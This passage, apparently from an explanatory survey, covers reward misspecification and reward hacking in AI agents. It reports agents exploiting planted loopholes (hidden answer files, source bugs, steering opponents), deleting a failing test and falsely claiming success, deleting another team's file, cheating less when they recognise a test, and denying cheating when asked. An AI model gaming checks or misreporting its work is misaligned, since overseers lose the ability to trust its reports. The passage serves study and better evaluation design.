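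Although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone, 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the true objective. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being free of thirst mattered more than being fed, and that being hungry and thirsty was worst. The participant then wrote the reward in the last column:

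| State of the agent | True objective | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

This reward is a reasonable rating of the four situations, but adding it up over 200 steps teaches the agent to stand at the water and keep drinking. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart and thirst returns after exactly ten steps. A trip to the food and back earns 2.7 on the way there, 1 for a single step of eating, −9 on the thirsty walk back and 0.3 for a drink. The total is −5 over 20 steps, while drinking for 20 steps earns 6.

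Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. In the transcripts, 83% of participants talked about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Knowing about the problem didn't always help. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But one of that participant's own rewards gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

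The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants fitted their reward too closely to their chosen algorithm, but the evidence is weaker. A participant counted if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final one by an average of four fed steps per episode under any of three standard algorithms. This criterion would also include someone who chose badly at the end of the hour. Some cases were severe, however. One participant dropped a reward that averaged about 28 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

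All this comes from one toy task, in which the true objective was known and took one line to write. Designers of real systems often don't have a true objective they can write down.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In a released product, users may be the first to notice a fault in the reward. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the research nonprofit MIRI, summarises the explanation OpenAI published that April. To give its models more personality, OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" persona. Responses that mentioned mischievous creatures scored higher than similar responses that didn't, so the models learned to mention them.

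OpenAI then trained new models on some of those responses, and the new models learned the same habit. This is harder to fix than a faulty reward in a simulator, because replacing the reward model doesn't remove the outputs already in the training data. Somebody also has to find them and filter them out.

Like the reward for the flipped brick, this reward was too broad because it accepted a sign of the persona in place of the persona itself. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for less obvious behaviour and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test that it couldn't convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. The study doesn't trace the behaviour to any particular reward.

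### Planting loopholes on purpose

Counting hacks is hard because someone has to recognise them. People read an agent's records slowly, and language models used as judges make mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming problems and found that a language-model judge worked very well in clear cases and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

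Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the judge by planting the loophole themselves. They took a collection of text games and gave the agent access to a small file system alongside each game. A program between the agent and the game checks every action, so it can record the moment the agent uses a planted loophole. There are four kinds:

- a hidden file that contains the answer
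- a bug in the game's source code, which the agent can read
- in two-player games, a file with the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents go into what the opponent reads on each turn, so that writing to it may steer the opponent

Researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. Each run was three games in a row, and it counted as a hack if the agent used a planted loophole in any of them.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug | Reading instructions | Steering the opponent | Average |
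|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

A model's rate for one loophole poorly predicts its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often of the 12 models and steered its opponent most often. The figures are also rough. Only five games had a planted bug, and each model played each of them five times, so a single run changes a model's bug-exploitation rate by 4 percentage points.

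In further experiments with five of the models, harder puzzles led to more hacking for most models and games. This is consistent with models taking shortcuts when honest attempts stop succeeding. Forbidding hacking in the instructions reduced it in every model but didn't eliminate it. Threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this pressure.

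In a series of ten *Wordle* games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues therefore call hacking "addictive", but there are plainer explanations. After the first hack, the model has already found the answer file and doesn't have to search for it again. Runs that contain a hack are also more likely to come from the models that hack most.

Planting a loophole still requires defining what counts as a hack, and that definition can be too broad or too narrow. The program flags any agent that reads the hidden answer file, even one that was only looking around, and it can't flag loopholes that nobody planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extended the method to realistic tasks in a computer terminal, partly to test whether a warning about known hacks also prevents hacks it doesn't mention.

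Finding a loophole in a test is also different from learning it in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on coding problems with an exploitable checker and measured how much its rewards differed from those of a secure checker. Across many variations, the models were very slow to learn to hack, or never did, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits.

### How often current models cheat

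In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

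| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table offers some support for the idea that newer models cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models all stayed below 20%. But the differences between developers are as large as those between generations. The order at the top is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

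Gray Swan also uses "reward hacking" more broadly than a designer of rewards would. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

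A model could also score well because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted loophole, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had an accidental flaw. In some of the tasks with planted loopholes, it misreported the numbers its solution used, so peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts of cheating for errors.

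This work took a few days, and peralice, who calls it very tentative, has since become less sure how to interpret it. If it holds up, a falling rate of exploiting planted loopholes may partly reflect better detection of them. Accidental flaws like the one in the benchmark task would then be a better test, but they are harder to count.

Cheating rates in other tests are often much higher. In July, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each run audited individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Explicit prohibitions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under one of the stricter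 prompts. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating by all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked.

These results predate the newest models, so they don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they show how much hacking rates depend on the task. On the tool-using tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), rates varied even more for a single model. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests this was because the second set let the model read the whole scoring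 function. The tasks in the second set were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

### Checks before training

The easiest check is to write down a few episodes and rank them by hand before adding up their rewards. A useful list includes an episode in which the agent does nothing, one that it ends early, one in which it repeats its highest-reward moment until time runs out, and some behaviour that a half-trained agent could manage. For the brick-stacking arm, such a list would have exposed the flaw in the reward for holding the brick, but it would have missed the flip because nobody had imagined one.

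Adding probabilities to the same list gives the indifference point, where two behaviors have the same expected return. This exposes a penalty that has the right sign but the wrong size. The designer needs a realistic estimate of how often things go wrong and how long an episode lasts. The calculation also has to use the rewards that reach the learner, after any clipping, and the algorithm's discount factor. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 can reverse whether a parked car or a crash has the higher return.

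If the task has a small version, designers can compute the best policy exactly, as Booth and colleagues did for their grids. This reveals behaviour that the designer never thought of, such as drinking forever. But a reward that works in one layout can fail in another, as 11 of the 30 participants' rewards did when the food moved to the opposite corner. Designers also can't tell from the best policy whether a learner will find it, or what other behaviour the learner will settle into along the way.

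When a checker decides whether a model has succeeded, the designer can test the checker by trying to make it misjudge answers. Empty answers, gibberish and programs that recognise the tests should all fail, while correct answers in unusual forms should pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past incidents into eight recurring flaws and turned them into a checklist for people who build tests of AI agents. Such a checklist will miss new kinds of flaws, but a capable model told to look for exploits may catch some of them. The instructions seem to matter, since EleutherAI's models seldom found exploits without them.

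A designer who has a separate measure of the true objective can keep it out of the reward and compare it with the reward in a short trial run. This can reveal a loophole that wasn't found by any check on paper, but only if the agent finds it during the trial. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, for example, a trial with a small neural network would not have revealed the stopped car.
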